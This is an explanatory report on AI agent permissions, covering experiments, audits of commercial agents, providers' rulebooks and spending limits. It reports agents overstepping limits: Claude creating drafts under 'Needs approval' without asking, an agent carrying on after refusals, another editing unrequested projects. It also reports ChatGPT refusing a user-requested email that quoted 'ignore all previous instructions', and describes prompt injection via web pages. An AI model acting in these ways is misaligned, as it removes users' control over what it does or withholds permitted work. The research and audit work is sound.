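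Some approvals also may not have been mistakes. Calling the airport to confirm a flight is outside the assigned task but hardly alarming, and most people in all three groups allowed it. The pattern is the same without that action, with combined approval rates of 32%, 40% and 61% for the other six.

### How far to trust the result

Yan published the planned analysis before collecting the main data, which makes it harder to pick a flattering result afterwards. Contrary to the published predictions, writing rules did not reliably save time, and the resulting outcomes matched participants' earlier wishes no better than the automated reviewer's did. The detailed breakdown of who approved what was exploratory.

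One weakness of the sample is that only 16 of the 35 people in the rule-writing group came from the original random assignment to the three groups. Yan recruited the rest later, for that group alone, because it was too small. The later recruits don't seem to have produced the result, since the gap in blocked overreach was slightly larger with just those 16, at 25 points compared with approving every action and 19 points compared with the automated reviewer. The gap with the automated reviewer is less secure because, unlike the gap with approving every action, it was no longer statistically reliable after a correction for making several comparisons.

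The study has a single author, who wrote the script and decided which actions counted as overreach. Nobody's money or messages were at stake, and the session took about 11 minutes. Someone whose own bank account was at risk might refuse more often, or might get tired after a month and refuse less.

The experiment's main gap, for people who accept defaults, is that no group worked under standing rules written by a provider. It shows that writing one's own rules can give weak protection, but it doesn't show that a provider would write better ones. A rough calculation from the data suggests that if everyone had kept a preset of "never" for private information and answered the other requests as they did, the rule-writing group would have blocked 54% of overreach instead of 40%. Keeping that preset would be harder in real use than in the script, where no required task involved private information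 as Yan defined it. An agent that helps with a real budget, for example, has to read bank transactions.

### Preferences without commitments

Of the 140 rules that participants wrote, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow", so only 26 decided anything in advance. Yan explains this with a distinction between a preference and a commitment. Someone who chooses "ask" for spending has expressed a preference for deciding case by case but hasn't committed to an answer, so her rule doesn't limit what the agent may end up buying.

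Choosing "ask" was often sensible. A "never" rule on spending would have blocked the ride to the airport, and an "allow" rule would have let the agent buy the lounge pass. Neither rule works well for a category that contains both kinds of purchase. Users might have found it easier to commit to a narrower rule, such as a limit on the amount or a list of recipients.

But people also avoided committing when their views seemed clear. Before the day began, participants judged two examples in each category. In 22 cases, members of the rule-writing group answered "allow" to both examples or "never" to both, but they wrote the corresponding rule in only 11 of these. In the private information category, "never" would have blocked two overreach actions with no downside, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask". They didn't know what would happen during the day, so avoiding a firm rule may have seemed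 prudent.

Listing "ask" between "allow" and "never" can make it look like a cautious compromise. Yan proposes showing people, before they choose, which kinds of actions they would be asked about and how often. For actions that can be undone, the agent could proceed after a short countdown unless the user stops it.

Participants in all three groups reported feeling in control, and their ratings did not differ reliably even though the level of protection did, probably because they had made the decisions themselves. A person who clicks "allow" on a lounge pass has controlled the purchase, whether or not it was part of the task, and she cannot see that people under another design refused it more often. Satisfaction surveys are therefore a poor way for providers to check whether their permission settings protect users.

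### What people say they will delegate

In 56 cases in the same experiment, a participant had said "never" to an example of an overreach action, then wrote an "ask" rule for its category and met the action itself during the day. They approved it in 24 of those cases, and 17 of the 35 participants did so at least once. A "never" on a questionnaire is therefore a weak guide to what someone will do when the assistant asks, though some participants may have had good reasons to change their minds once they saw the details.

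The pattern was similar for spending. Of 35 participants, 31 chose "ask", so hardly anyone was willing to let the assistant decide alone. When the assistant then offered the lounge pass, which nobody had requested, 61% of those it asked agreed to buy it.

Software professionals also describe firm limits. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 of them between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. In the survey, 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 59% said the same about email or other personal information. Only 23% ruled out letting an agent delete files. Nearly all (98%) were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions.

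These answers can conflict, because permission to read an inbox is read-only but exposes most of what people call sensitive. A provider that considered only the preference for read-only access could justify a default that most of the same respondents say they would never accept. The survey drew its respondents from professional contacts and online communities, so its percentages may not hold for all developers, let alone for people buying laptops. It does suggest that a permission's wording affects how dangerous it sounds.

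### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to approve requests with less and less attention as they pile up. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 34% of respondents said they had become less careful over time and 21% said they approved requests by default. About 48% believed they read requests carefully. These figures are self-reported, and Salerno and colleagues think the 34% is probably an underestimate.

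Developers gave some of the reasons in interviews. One complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster. Another worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests became familiar. A third said they nearly abandoned review when a deadline was three hours away. Some instead ran the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what it can damage, and gave it more freedom there.

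Salerno and colleagues also cite a report that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its requests. A rate that high could come from attentive users whose agent mostly asks for reasonable things. In Yan's experiment, the people who judged every action approved about 94% of the required ones but only 40% of the overreaching ones. To detect fatigue, a provider would have to know how often users approve requests they should refuse, and how that rate changes by the hundredth or thousandth request.

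Yan's results don't fit a simple account of fatigue either, since the people who saw the most requests blocked the most overreach. Eighteen decisions in one sitting are probably too few to wear anyone down. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes users who face hundreds of requests per session and turn on "YOLO mode", a setting that allows everything without asking. It analyses 290 reports of trouble. User review contributed to the trouble in 105 of them, and automatic approval played a part in 80 of those 105. Such reports over-represent settings that cause trouble, so the numbers don't show how common it is to turn on YOLO mode.

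In 31 of the reports, the requests were also uninformative. An agent may ask to run a program called setup.py, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the program contains. A user who reads every word of such a request still doesn't learn what will happen to her files. Receiving fewer requests would help her only if the remaining ones described their effects.

Refusing an agent's requests has limits too. One developer in Salerno and colleagues' study turned down several requests from a coding agent, and the agent then stopped asking and carried on. The developer could not tell whether it had found an acceptable route or had got around the refusals. Another developer gave an agent access to a whole workspace for work on one project, and the agent also changed other projects, which it had permission to do but had not been asked to do. Salerno and colleagues recommend that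 users be able to reject an entire approach as well as a single step.

The timing of requests may matter as much as their number. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhou and colleagues in which 48 participants preferred confirming intermediate steps to approving everything at the end. An early error can spoil all the later work, so a question at the right point can save effort. Michael and Roesner found that commercial agents often offer a cruder choice between repeated manual approval and automated review that users can't easily inspect.

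### Sorting tools by their consequences

A rule such as "never delete anything" works only if software can tell which tools delete things. Yan avoided this problem in the experiment by assigning each action to a category in advance. In a separate test of a solution, a language model read each tool's name, description and list of inputs and labelled the tool's consequences. Agents reach these tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for services to offer their functions to agents.

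Three people independently labelled 120 tools, deliberately including ambiguous and risky ones, and their labels served as the correct answers. Yan used 20 tools to refine the model's instructions and the other 100 to test it. The model identified the main consequence of 90% of the test tools, but it got the complete set of consequences exactly right for only 69%. The complete set matters because a tool that mainly edits a document may also be able to delete it.

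The model matched the complete set for 72.5% of the 120 tools. Searching names and descriptions for words such as "delete" matched it for 43.3%. Sorting tools into the broad levels that OAuth consent screens often use (read, write and administer) matched it for only 16.7%, because these levels give little information about whether a tool spends money or sends a message.

Yan then simulated a "never" rule for each type of action. The software failed to stop 14% of the tools that the rule should have blocked, and it wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending doubtful cases to the user reduced missed tools to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. The model often gave wrong labels with high confidence, so having it flag uncertain labels could catch only some of the errors. When Yan had the model label ten difficult tools ten times each, five received different labels across runs.

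The test set was hard by design, so everyday error rates may be lower. But all the descriptions were honest. Suppliers write the descriptions of their own tools, and Yan did not test descriptions that disguise a dangerous function. The model also judged what a tool can do in general, without seeing what the agent was about to do with it. Yan concludes that such a classifier isn't reliable enough to serve as a security boundary on its own.

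A user therefore doesn't have full control over a rule she writes. She chooses the word "never", but the tool's supplier describes what the tool does, and the provider's model determines whether her rule applies. Even a clear rule against deleting her photographs may have no effect if the tool that permanently deletes them is described as "archive old items".

### Turning one decision into a wider rule

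If people won't write rules in advance, software could try to learn them from what people approve. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran a user study of what influences decisions about access to data, then built an assistant that predicts a user's later decisions. According to Salerno and colleagues, the assistant combines the context of a request with the user's earlier answers. This could spare users many routine questions, and it allows for differences in what people want.

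A simpler method turns a single answer into a rule. Suppose a user lets her agent send her flight details to her sister. The resulting rule could allow the agent to send flight details to her sister, to send her sister anything, or to send flight details to anyone in her contacts. All three rules fit her one decision, but they would lead to very different results the next time.

In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) built a system for testing such designs. They compared six permission assistants in three scenarios, using three kinds of simulated user instead of real people. One assistant turns a single decision into a broader rule. According to Yan's summary, a rule that suited the first case did not always suit a later one. No design was best in every test. Brigham and colleagues report that input from users can greatly strengthen privacy and security, and that help from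 AI can make the decisions less tiring.

Simulated users make it easy to compare many designs under identical conditions, including designs that would be risky to try on real accounts. But their answers depend on the assumptions that researchers built into them. Brigham and colleagues accounted for permission fatigue and conclude that designers must do the same. Experiments with real people are needed to show whether they tire of permission requests in the way the simulated users do.

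Fatigue is also the main objection to software that learns from users' approvals. Salerno and colleagues argue that repeated clicks on "allow" may reflect habit or a deadline, so software should not treat them as proof that the user wants the same decision made for her in future. In Yan's rule-writing group, a system that learned from approvals would have classified most of the people who were asked as willing to let an assistant read their private messages. Yet some people in that group approved actions they had ruled out in the questionnaire a few minutes earlier.

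Yan suggests that the software propose a narrow rule after several similar decisions and let the user confirm it. If the user keeps approving messages to one person, for instance, the software could offer to allow messages to that person while still asking about everyone else. The user might be willing to commit to a rule that narrow. But the provider would decide when to offer a rule and how broad to make it, and a tired user may accept it as readily as any other default.

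## Audits of deployed assistants and their published rules

Researchers choose the permission settings that people see in an experiment, but the provider chooses them in a commercial agent. Outsiders can find out what the provider chose by opening an account and trying the settings, or by reading the rules that some developers publish for their models. Trying a product shows how it behaved on a particular day, while the published rules describe how the developer wants its models to behave.

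### From a user's choice to a working limit

Michael and Roesner combined a review of research with a hands-on test of products. For the review, they followed citations from well-known papers on agent security and collected 30 proposals. They excluded nine, such as those that applied one policy to all users, and studied the other 21 closely. All 21 take the individual user into account, if only through her request.

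They divide the handling of a permission into three stages. Specification covers how the user states her wishes and how the system records them. Derivation turns her statement into the policy that the system uses internally. Enforcement is how the system detects actions that would break this policy.

If the laptop buyer could write her own limit, she might type a specification such as "spend no more than $800, including delivery". A language model might then derive a rule that compares the order's total with $800, and ordinary code at the checkout would enforce it. If the model left delivery out of the rule, the code would apply that mistake every time, while her settings page still displayed the limit she typed.

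The 21 proposals differ at every stage. Five predict a policy from the user's request and its context, with no further input from her. Six accept plain language, and five offer fixed choices such as "always", "once" and "never" (one system, AC4A, does both). The rest use labels that mark information as public or private, or rules in a set format, and one, AgentSpec, accepts program code. Formats that let a user express herself more exactly also require her to learn more first.

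Ten systems use an AI model to derive the policy, either by predicting it or by translating the user's words. Nine can apply what the user specified unchanged. To enforce the policy, 12 use ordinary code, which always gives the same answer for the same action. Others use a model to judge each action or write the checking code, and a hidden command on a web page could mislead that model as well as the agent.

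Michael and Roesner looked for a system that requires little effort from users, states policies in formally precise terms and enforces them with ordinary code. They concluded that none of the 21 systems does all three. But they list one system, FORGE, under all three criteria, so the conclusion seems to depend on how strictly they classified it.

People who accept defaults have more reason to care about what these systems are meant to protect against. Six of the 21 proposals don't specify this. Of the rest, only GAAP treats the agent's provider as a possible threat, and the threat it addresses is private data reaching the provider's servers. The others mostly guard against a well-meaning agent that makes mistakes or follows hidden commands. None of the 21 therefore appears to address a provider that sets a spending limit too high.

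Only six of the proposals clearly let a user change or withdraw a permission later, and two of those make her wait until the current session ends. Two others learn from her answers but give her no way to undo what they have learned. Commercial products did better on this point, although one had a serious gap.

### Five products in May and June 2026

In the second part of their study, Michael and Roesner tested five products from Anthropic and OpenAI between late May and early June 2026. These were the Claude and ChatGPT chatbots; Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's Codex, which are agents that work on a user's own computer; and ChatGPT's agent mode, in which the model operates a browser on a remote machine.

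The auditors created new accounts in a clean environment and looked through the menus for permission settings. They connected the chatbots to a test Gmail account, gave the desktop agents a local folder and set tasks that the permission should cover, such as drafting and sending an email. They repeated the tasks under each available setting, then withdrew the permission and checked whether the agent had lost access.

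| Product | What the user could set | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Approve or refuse each action | It asked every time, with no way to approve in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | Nothing for the remote browser | It opened Gmail without asking |
| Codex | Approve each action, or turn on an automated reviewer | The reviewer was off by default and, once on, covered every tool in the session |
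| Claude chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" | It created email drafts under "Needs approval" without asking |
| Claude Cowork | Grant access to a folder when asked | Old sessions kept the access |

One ChatGPT mode required users to approve every action, while the other required no approval. In chat mode, ChatGPT needed permission to access Gmail, but the remote browser reached it by another route. A user who had refused permission might reasonably have thought that the agent could not access her mail.

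With "Needs approval" selected, the Claude chatbot created a draft without asking, and the browser's log marked the action as needing no approval. When Michael and Roesner asked Claude why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request. They conclude that a language model sometimes reviews actions under this setting without telling the user. No setting guarantees that Claude will ask every time, so the only sure way for a user to prevent unapproved actions is to disable the tool.

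The log supports the finding that Claude skipped the question, but it doesn't show what made the decision. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, and a fixed rule that exempts drafts could have produced the same log entry. The action was also mild, since a draft stays in the account until someone sends it, and the testers had asked for one. But the setting's label led users to expect a question. If the product treats a request for a draft as approval of the draft, users need to know which other requests it treats the same way.

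Michael and Roesner found no way within Claude Cowork to revoke the folder access a user had given to earlier sessions. A new session started without those permissions, as users would expect. But the old sessions stayed in the app's history, and they still had their access when reopened, including permission to delete files. To remove it, a user had to block it through the operating system, where possible, or uninstall Cowork.

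Codex was more open about its automated reviewer, because users could see the setting and turn it off. But the setting covered every tool in a session, so users could not let the reviewer handle file edits while still deciding on other actions themselves.

In one test, automated checks made an agent stricter. Michael and Roesner asked ChatGPT to send an email that imitated a common attack by including an instruction to ignore all previous instructions. ChatGPT refused and cited OpenAI's safety checks, even though the user had requested the email herself. This failure is less risky than an unannounced approval, but in both cases the user doesn't have the final say.

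Michael and Roesner argue that frequent approval requests create the appearance of control, even as products leave users less actual control over permissions.

### Wider surveys of commercial agents

Five products from two companies are a small sample, and other studies cover more of the market in less depth. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) covers 21 agent systems in production as of April 2026. Of these, 14 had policy specification, 15 had runtime approval, and 16 had scope configuration, which determines what an agent can reach. So most products give people some way to set limits, and ChatGPT's agent mode is probably atypical in offering none for its browser.

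Counts like these record whether a feature exists, not how well it works. Claude's "Needs approval" setting would presumably count as runtime approval, even though the product sometimes did not ask for approval.

Wang and colleagues argue that agent security is fundamentally about how agents and people interact, not just about algorithms. Michael and Roesner agree that users need control and transparency, but they want enforcement to depend less on users' answers. The experiments on approval support Michael and Roesner's caution, because people allowed much of the overreach that an "ask" rule showed them.

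Yi Evie Zhang and Ge Wang studied 18 web agents for *Towards Human-Centered Agent Authorization*, which they presented at the CHI conference on human–computer interaction in April 2026. According to Michael and Roesner, Zhang and Wang found overly coarse permissions, missing or deceptive options for withdrawing access, and a gap between the permission a user gives during an interaction and the permission that takes effect in the system.

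Users can easily miss how much access they are giving an agent. A person might click "allow" when an agent offers to find one receipt in her email, and thereby let it read her whole mailbox until she disconnects it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes a grant, which hands part of the user's authority to the agent under stated conditions, from an approval, which is an explicit confirmation that permits a sensitive operation or widens the grant. In these terms, the user made a grant over all her mail when she thought she was approving a single search.

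Browsers with built-in agents, such as ChatGPT Atlas and Chrome with Gemini, add limits that users never see. Ordinary browsers follow the same-origin policy, which stops a page on one website from reading what the user has open on another. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) studied seven browsers with agents and found that they handle this policy in widely differing ways. In the least restrictive designs, a malicious site that slips commands to the agent can use it to get around the policy. People who give identical instructions in different browsers may therefore face quite different risks because of a design choice they didn't know about.

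### What a walkthrough misses, and what has changed

All five products that Michael and Roesner tested are closed-source, so they could observe what the agents did but not the policies inside them. They could not establish how an automated reviewer reaches its decisions or how often it gets them wrong. A few tasks on a test account also don't show how often a problem affects ordinary users, or whether anyone has lost money or data through it. Agents can respond differently to the same request, so a single odd result might be chance. They therefore repeated the Claude test with fresh sessions in June and July 2026, and got the same behaviour at least three times. They reported the behaviour to Anthropic on 2 July.

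Some of these products have changed models since the audit, which used GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini for the OpenAI products. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that GPT-5.6 Sol began to reach paying ChatGPT users on 9 July 2026, and OpenAI has since begun to roll out GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex. The July entry covers who gets the new model and what it is for, but not how ChatGPT asks for permission. If a model helps to decide when to ask, replacing it can change an agent's behaviour even if the settings page looks the same. The results from May and June are therefore good evidence of what these companies were willing to ship, but a less reliable guide to what a user would encounter today.

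New features can also bring new kinds of approval. OpenAI now lets an agent pay with a stored card on websites that accept this kind of payment. The user's approval lets the agent attempt the purchase, but the merchant can still reject the order. OpenAI warns users that their approval alone does not confirm an order and that they should check the merchant's confirmation.

The release notes also show how a provider can change a default after people have accepted it. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened GPT-5.2's standard reasoning time because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. The same update accidentally shortened "Extended", the setting for people who wanted longer reasoning, and OpenAI restored it on 4 February, more than three weeks later. Until then, users who had chosen "Extended" got shorter reasoning than before and were unlikely to notice from the settings menu. A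 provider could change a default permission in the same way, although reasoning time is not itself a permission.

Sometimes the model changes without any action by the user. When OpenAI retired its GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on newer ones. That month it also made the smaller GPT-5.4 mini a fallback for paying users who reach their usage limit on the main model. A switch in the middle of a task could weaken or strengthen a limit set by instruction, such as a budget stated in a request.

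OpenAI says that users preferred faster responses but gives no figures. Data on approvals is also self-reported. The provider holds the logs, so outsiders can't check a number such as the 93% approval rate reported for Claude Code. A walkthrough can't fill this gap because it records only the researchers' own clicks. Outsiders would learn more if providers published how many users switch on automatic review.

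### Who may override whom

Published rulebooks describe which instructions the model is trained to put first, information that a walkthrough can't provide. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks instructions by their source. It uses "developer" for a business that builds on OpenAI's models, such as the software company or the cashback site in the laptop purchase. The table uses "business" instead, and its laptop examples are invented.

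| Level | Who writes the instruction | Who can override it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, in the Spec and its detailed policies | Nobody, within a conversation | Refuse to help build a bomb |
| System | OpenAI, in the Spec or in messages that users may not see | OpenAI | Rules that vary with the user's age |
| Developer | The business | OpenAI | "Buy only from shops on our list" |
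| User | The user | OpenAI and the business | "Spend up to $800" |
| Guideline | OpenAI | The business and the user, even by implication | Avoid swearing |
| No authority | Websites, tools and quoted text | – | A sentence on a shop's page |

OpenAI also writes defaults at the developer and user levels. The user-level defaults include truthfulness and objectivity. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), only an explicit instruction can override these, so that a vague hint doesn't make the model drift from them. Guidelines can be overridden implicitly. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate has lifted the guideline against swearing.

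Suppose the laptop buyer finds a cheaper machine at a shop outside the site's list and tells the agent to buy it there. No root or system rule covers where to buy a laptop. The cashback site has told the agent to buy only from listed shops, and its instruction outranks hers, so the agent should not place the order. If the site had given no such instruction, the agent should follow her request. If she later raised her own limit from $800 to $900, the new limit would replace the old one, because a later instruction overrides an earlier one at the same level. If the shop's page contained the sentence "this shop is now on the trusted list", the agent should not treat it as an instruction.

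Anthropic ranks helpfulness last among Claude's considerations. Buying from an unlisted shop raises no obvious safety or ethical problem, and the site's list and the buyer's request are both matters of helpfulness, so the ranking alone doesn't determine which the agent should follow. The ranking would matter more if the site told the agent to hide a recurring charge from the buyer, because ethics would then count against the instruction no matter who gave it. Under OpenAI's order, the outcome would depend on whether a higher-level rule forbids the concealment, for instance because it breaks the law.

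When nobody has given an instruction, the model follows OpenAI's defaults. In September 2025, OpenAI added the two principles for agents that matter most here. An agent should act only within a scope that the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to, including permitted actions and costs. It should also keep side effects small, tell the user about irreversible actions and prefer reversible ones. OpenAI wants the model to balance this caution against finishing the task quickly and effectively.

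These principles leave a lot to the model's judgement. If the buyer asked for "a replacement laptop" without naming a sum, the model would have to guess how much she had implicitly agreed to spend. By its own account, Claude made such a guess when it treated a request to write an email as permission to create the draft. Written principles can require a model to be careful with other people's money, but a user who wants a definite ceiling still needs someone to choose a number.

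### When a tool's output counts as an instruction

Under OpenAI's Model Spec, text from websites and tools has no authority by default. This defends against hidden commands, but an agent that applied the rule strictly would also ignore instructions the user would normally want it to follow, such as a note in a project folder on how to format the files. In October 2025 OpenAI clarified that models may sometimes treat relevant tool output as having implicit authority, if doing so fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects.

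The clarification makes agents more useful, but it also adds a judgement that an attacker can try to influence. Attackers will naturally present the commands on a hostile page as relevant to the user's task. Zhou and Zhang distinguish more firmly between information that may inform a decision and sources entitled to authorise one. In their example, an assistant has to send a report to a designated person. A trusted company directory may supply evidence of who that person is, but an entry in the directory cannot authorise sending the report to anyone else.

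On this view, the agent in the laptop purchase may use the trusted-seller list to confirm that a shop is on it, but text in the same file shouldn't be able to raise the spending cap. Software can enforce this separation by reading only the shop's entry. A model that reads the whole file has to maintain the separation itself.

Zhou and Zhang point out that the conditions behind an approval can change before the action happens. A queued message may go out after its recipient's contact details have changed or the user has withdrawn her approval. The old Cowork sessions had a related problem, because a permission given for one piece of work remained long after the work had ended.

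### Businesses between the developer and the user

OpenAI gives businesses broad latitude to set instructions for their users, trusting that a business with overly restrictive rules will lose out to competitors. This is reasonable because users notice rules that are too strict and may go elsewhere, but competition is a weaker check on rules that are too loose.

The argument also depends on users knowing who set the rule that stopped them. OpenAI says users may be unaware of the messages a business sends to the model, and that the business's goals may not align with theirs. A buyer told only that the agent "can't order from this shop" could blame the model, the shop or her bank.

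Some of OpenAI's commitments address conflicts of interest. OpenAI says the Spec commits it to optimising its models' responses for users' benefit, not for revenue or for keeping them on the site when that does them no good. It also promises never to use system messages in its own products, such as ChatGPT, to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity. These promises cover the model and OpenAI's own conduct, so the cashback site could still earn a fee on each sale and list the shops that pay it most.

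OpenAI stresses that the Spec covers only the model. It does not cover other parts of the product, such as memory, monitoring and the software that enforces policies. ChatGPT's agent mode could therefore have followed every published rule in the audit and still have offered no permission settings for its browser.

### Rules that an employer manages

At work, an employer can make many of the choices that consumers make for themselves. Owners of ChatGPT workspaces for companies and schools decide whether their members get a new model. They can turn on GPT-6.1 Sol for the whole workspace or through a custom role, so two colleagues may give the same instruction to different models. OpenAI has also let enterprise customers make the smaller GPT-5.4 mini the default for requests that ChatGPT routes automatically.

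An employer has good reasons to set rules that employees can't override. It knows which files are confidential, and it may have legal duties that employees don't know about. In Zhou and Zhang's terms, the organisation's policy bounds whatever a user grants to an agent, so an employee who clicks "approve" can't authorise the agent to send out a document that the company forbids her to send herself. Michael and Roesner make a related point about customer service agents, which serve many people with different aims. Such an agent must not let one customer decide what it may do, because that customer could then use it against the others.

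Employees have weaker transparency protections than consumers. OpenAI commits to giving users of its own consumer products easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information and insight into the important rules behind a model's behaviour. It encourages workplace administrators to follow the same principles but, within its usage policies, doesn't require them to. OpenAI responds that anyone can get a transparent experience from its consumer products. But an employee whose work agent has just refused a task can't learn the reason by opening a private account, even if that may be enough for someone with a general question.

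### Who writes the rulebook

Anyone at OpenAI can comment on the Model Spec or propose changes. According to OpenAI, dozens of people have contributed text, and staff from several departments approve the final version. The process draws on more kinds of knowledge than a single author would have. It also recreates Nissenbaum's problem of many hands, because outsiders can't tell who argued for a particular default or what the objections were.

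OpenAI gives two main reasons for publishing detailed rules instead of telling a capable model to be helpful and safe. First, written rules let people tell whether an odd behaviour is a fault or intended. Second, greater intelligence doesn't settle disagreements about values, so without written rules the model would make those choices itself and nobody could debate them. Both reasons apply to agents that spend money. A buyer who knows the intended rule can complain either that the agent broke it or that the rule is bad, and the two complaints need different fixes.

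Someone reading OpenAI's Model Spec can't assume that the model follows it. OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models. Models can also fall short, according to OpenAI, because training may lag behind a new rule or accidentally teach something that conflicts with it. Training can't cover every situation either, and a model may behave correctly in training for the wrong reasons and then break the rules in a new setting.

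To measure how far its models fall short of its Model Spec, OpenAI has published a set of test scenarios that covers as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a few examples. It reports that newer models comply more often and believes that most of the improvement is real. It concedes that the comparison slightly favours newer models, because it tests older ones against rules written after their release. The tests are OpenAI's own, but they are public, so other researchers can run them.

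People outside OpenAI can influence the Spec through feedback forms, public criticism and a programme called collective alignment, which gathers the public's views on how models should behave. OpenAI credits this programme with some of its September 2025 changes to the Spec. The release notes mention clearer wording on the confidentiality of system and developer messages, along with "several other improvements based on public input". They omit the number of participants, how OpenAI chose them and which of their proposals it rejected.

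The same update contained the two principles for agents, on scope and on side effects. The notes link these principles to the release of ChatGPT's agent and related research and don't mention public input. Even a large, representative consultation on the Spec would leave most of an agent's practical limits unchanged, because participants would comment on the model's conduct and not on settings such as a preset spending cap.

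## Agents that trade and pay: who sets the limits and whose data they use

Under OpenAI's Model Spec, an agent should stay within the costs its user has agreed to, but a fixed spending cap has to come from another source. Financial companies now offer three main designs for limiting agents. A trading platform can check each order against limits stored on its own servers. A payment system can require a signed record of what the user approved. Software can check each transaction on a blockchain (a shared ledger whose completed transactions are very hard to reverse) against a written policy before it goes through.

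Most of the evidence about these products comes from the companies that make them. Their documentation describes how a control is meant to work and what it doesn't cover, but not how well it works in practice. In Michael and Roesner's audit, Claude created email drafts without asking under a setting called "Needs approval", which is a reason for caution.

### Platform limits at Coinbase

Coinbase is an American cryptocurrency exchange that also offers shares and derivatives. Its service for agents lets users connect an assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT to their accounts. When Coinbase launched the service, it told users that they would "soon" be able to set exact rules on trade size and spending, so agents could trade before users could set these limits. Coinbase released Agent Controls in November 2026. According to The Paypers, a payments news site, users can now set a maximum size for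 each trade, limit the total traded in 24 hours, and choose a percentage loss at which the agent must stop. Coinbase has not yet released a planned control over which products an agent may trade.

Coinbase defines the types of limit, and the user sets the amounts through her own account, which requires a password and two-factor authentication. The agent can read its limits but can't change them, because Coinbase's servers store them and check every new or edited order against them. A hidden command on a web page might trick the agent into proposing a bad trade, but it could not raise the limits.

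Coinbase says of agents' trading limits, "If you set no limits, orders aren't capped." Setting a limit of zero has the opposite effect and pauses all the agent's orders. A penalty default would instead start at zero. Coinbase charges trading fees, so low caps could reduce its income, but nothing in its documentation shows that this is why it set no default cap.

Some limits apply to everyone. An agent can't withdraw money from Coinbase, and it can use only the tools its users approved when they connected it. Coinbase also advises users to create a separate portfolio for the agent and fund it with only what they are willing to risk, so that the balance works as a cap. But users have to set this up themselves on the website, and these portfolios hold only ordinary cryptocurrency, not shares or derivatives.

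Circle, which issues the digital dollar USDC, limits its agent wallets to 100 USDC a month by default, and the user needs an emailed code to change the limit. MetaMask's agent wallet asks the user to set a 24-hour limit at the first transaction, then asks for two-factor approval for anything that would exceed it, according to the company's *Outflow policy*.

In Carroll and colleagues' pension model, Circle's preset would count as a low default, while MetaMask's approach would count as an active decision, where users must choose for themselves. Which works better depends on how much users' needs vary and how long they put off changing a setting. The three companies' documentation has no figures on how many users change their limits or how much users lose, so it doesn't show which preset serves them best.

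### What a spending cap counts

A $100 cap can allow more spending at one company than at another, because companies count spending differently. Coinbase counts an order at its estimated value when the agent submits it, excluding fees. A market order, which executes at the best available price, can therefore cost more than the estimate. The user can avoid this on a purchase by having the agent specify the exact amount to spend. Coinbase's caps also don't apply when an agent closes a position, which is sensible because a cap that blocked the sale could trap the user in a losing investment.

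MetaMask counts everything that leaves the wallet in a trade toward the agent's limit. If an agent swaps $10 of USDC for another coin and then swaps that coin for a third, it has used $20 of the limit, even though only $10 was ever at risk. Volume limits therefore track how much an agent trades better than how much it could lose. Limits on single orders, however, don't cap total trading. With a $100 cap per order and no daily limit, an agent that traded once a minute could place $144,000 of orders in a day by trading the same money back and forth.

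Coinbase's automatic stop is closer to what most users care about, but it takes effect only after a loss. According to The Paypers, it halts the agent's trading until the user turns trading back on. It doesn't sell what the agent has already bought, so the loss can keep growing until the user steps in.

Agents on Coinbase can also pay for market data, and here the user has less control. The server caps each payment at 5 USDC. The user can lower that cap for a single request, but this doesn't limit the total across many requests. Coinbase suggests a prompt telling the agent to spend no more than 1 USDC in total, but warns that its server doesn't enforce this instruction. The same agent can therefore have an enforced cap on its trades, while the limit on its research spending depends on the agent following the prompt. Coinbase says other account controls may apply, but without them 100 payments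 could cost 500 USDC.

Whether the user can approve a trade depends partly on which assistant she connects. In Coinbase's tests, Claude showed a preview and asked for confirmation, while ChatGPT placed the order in one turn. Claude's desktop app refused most orders that its web version placed. Less capable models sometimes chose the wrong product, such as a trade against US dollars when the user wanted one against USDC. Coinbase recommends telling such models to ask before they place an order, which is again a limit set by instruction. The documentation mentions confirmation cards in ChatGPT, so the way a user connects her assistant may matter as well.

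### What a signed mandate records

Coinbase can check an agent's orders because it runs the market where the agent trades. A shopping agent may buy from thousands of shops, none of which knows what the user asked for. Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025 to let shops and payment companies check the user's request for themselves, using digitally signed mandates.

A signer makes a digital signature with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed the text and that it hasn't changed since. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a Checkout Mandate covers the goods and a Payment Mandate covers the money. Both refer to the same order, so an agent can't use a mandate for one order to pay for another.

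In the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a user who is present approves a "closed" mandate for a finished order. Version 0.2 also lets an agent buy while the user is away. The user first approves "open" mandates that set conditions, and the agent later closes them by signing a specific order with its own key. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of buying a pair of shoes when the price falls below $100.

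Suppose the laptop buyer uses an agent of this kind. The agent drafts an open Payment Mandate with a ceiling of $800, and she approves it. The agent then finds the laptop that costs $779, or $825 with delivery and tax. The credential provider, the company that holds her card details, compares the total with the ceiling and refuses to release a means of payment. The mandate allows ordinary code to enforce the limit she gave the agent as an instruction.

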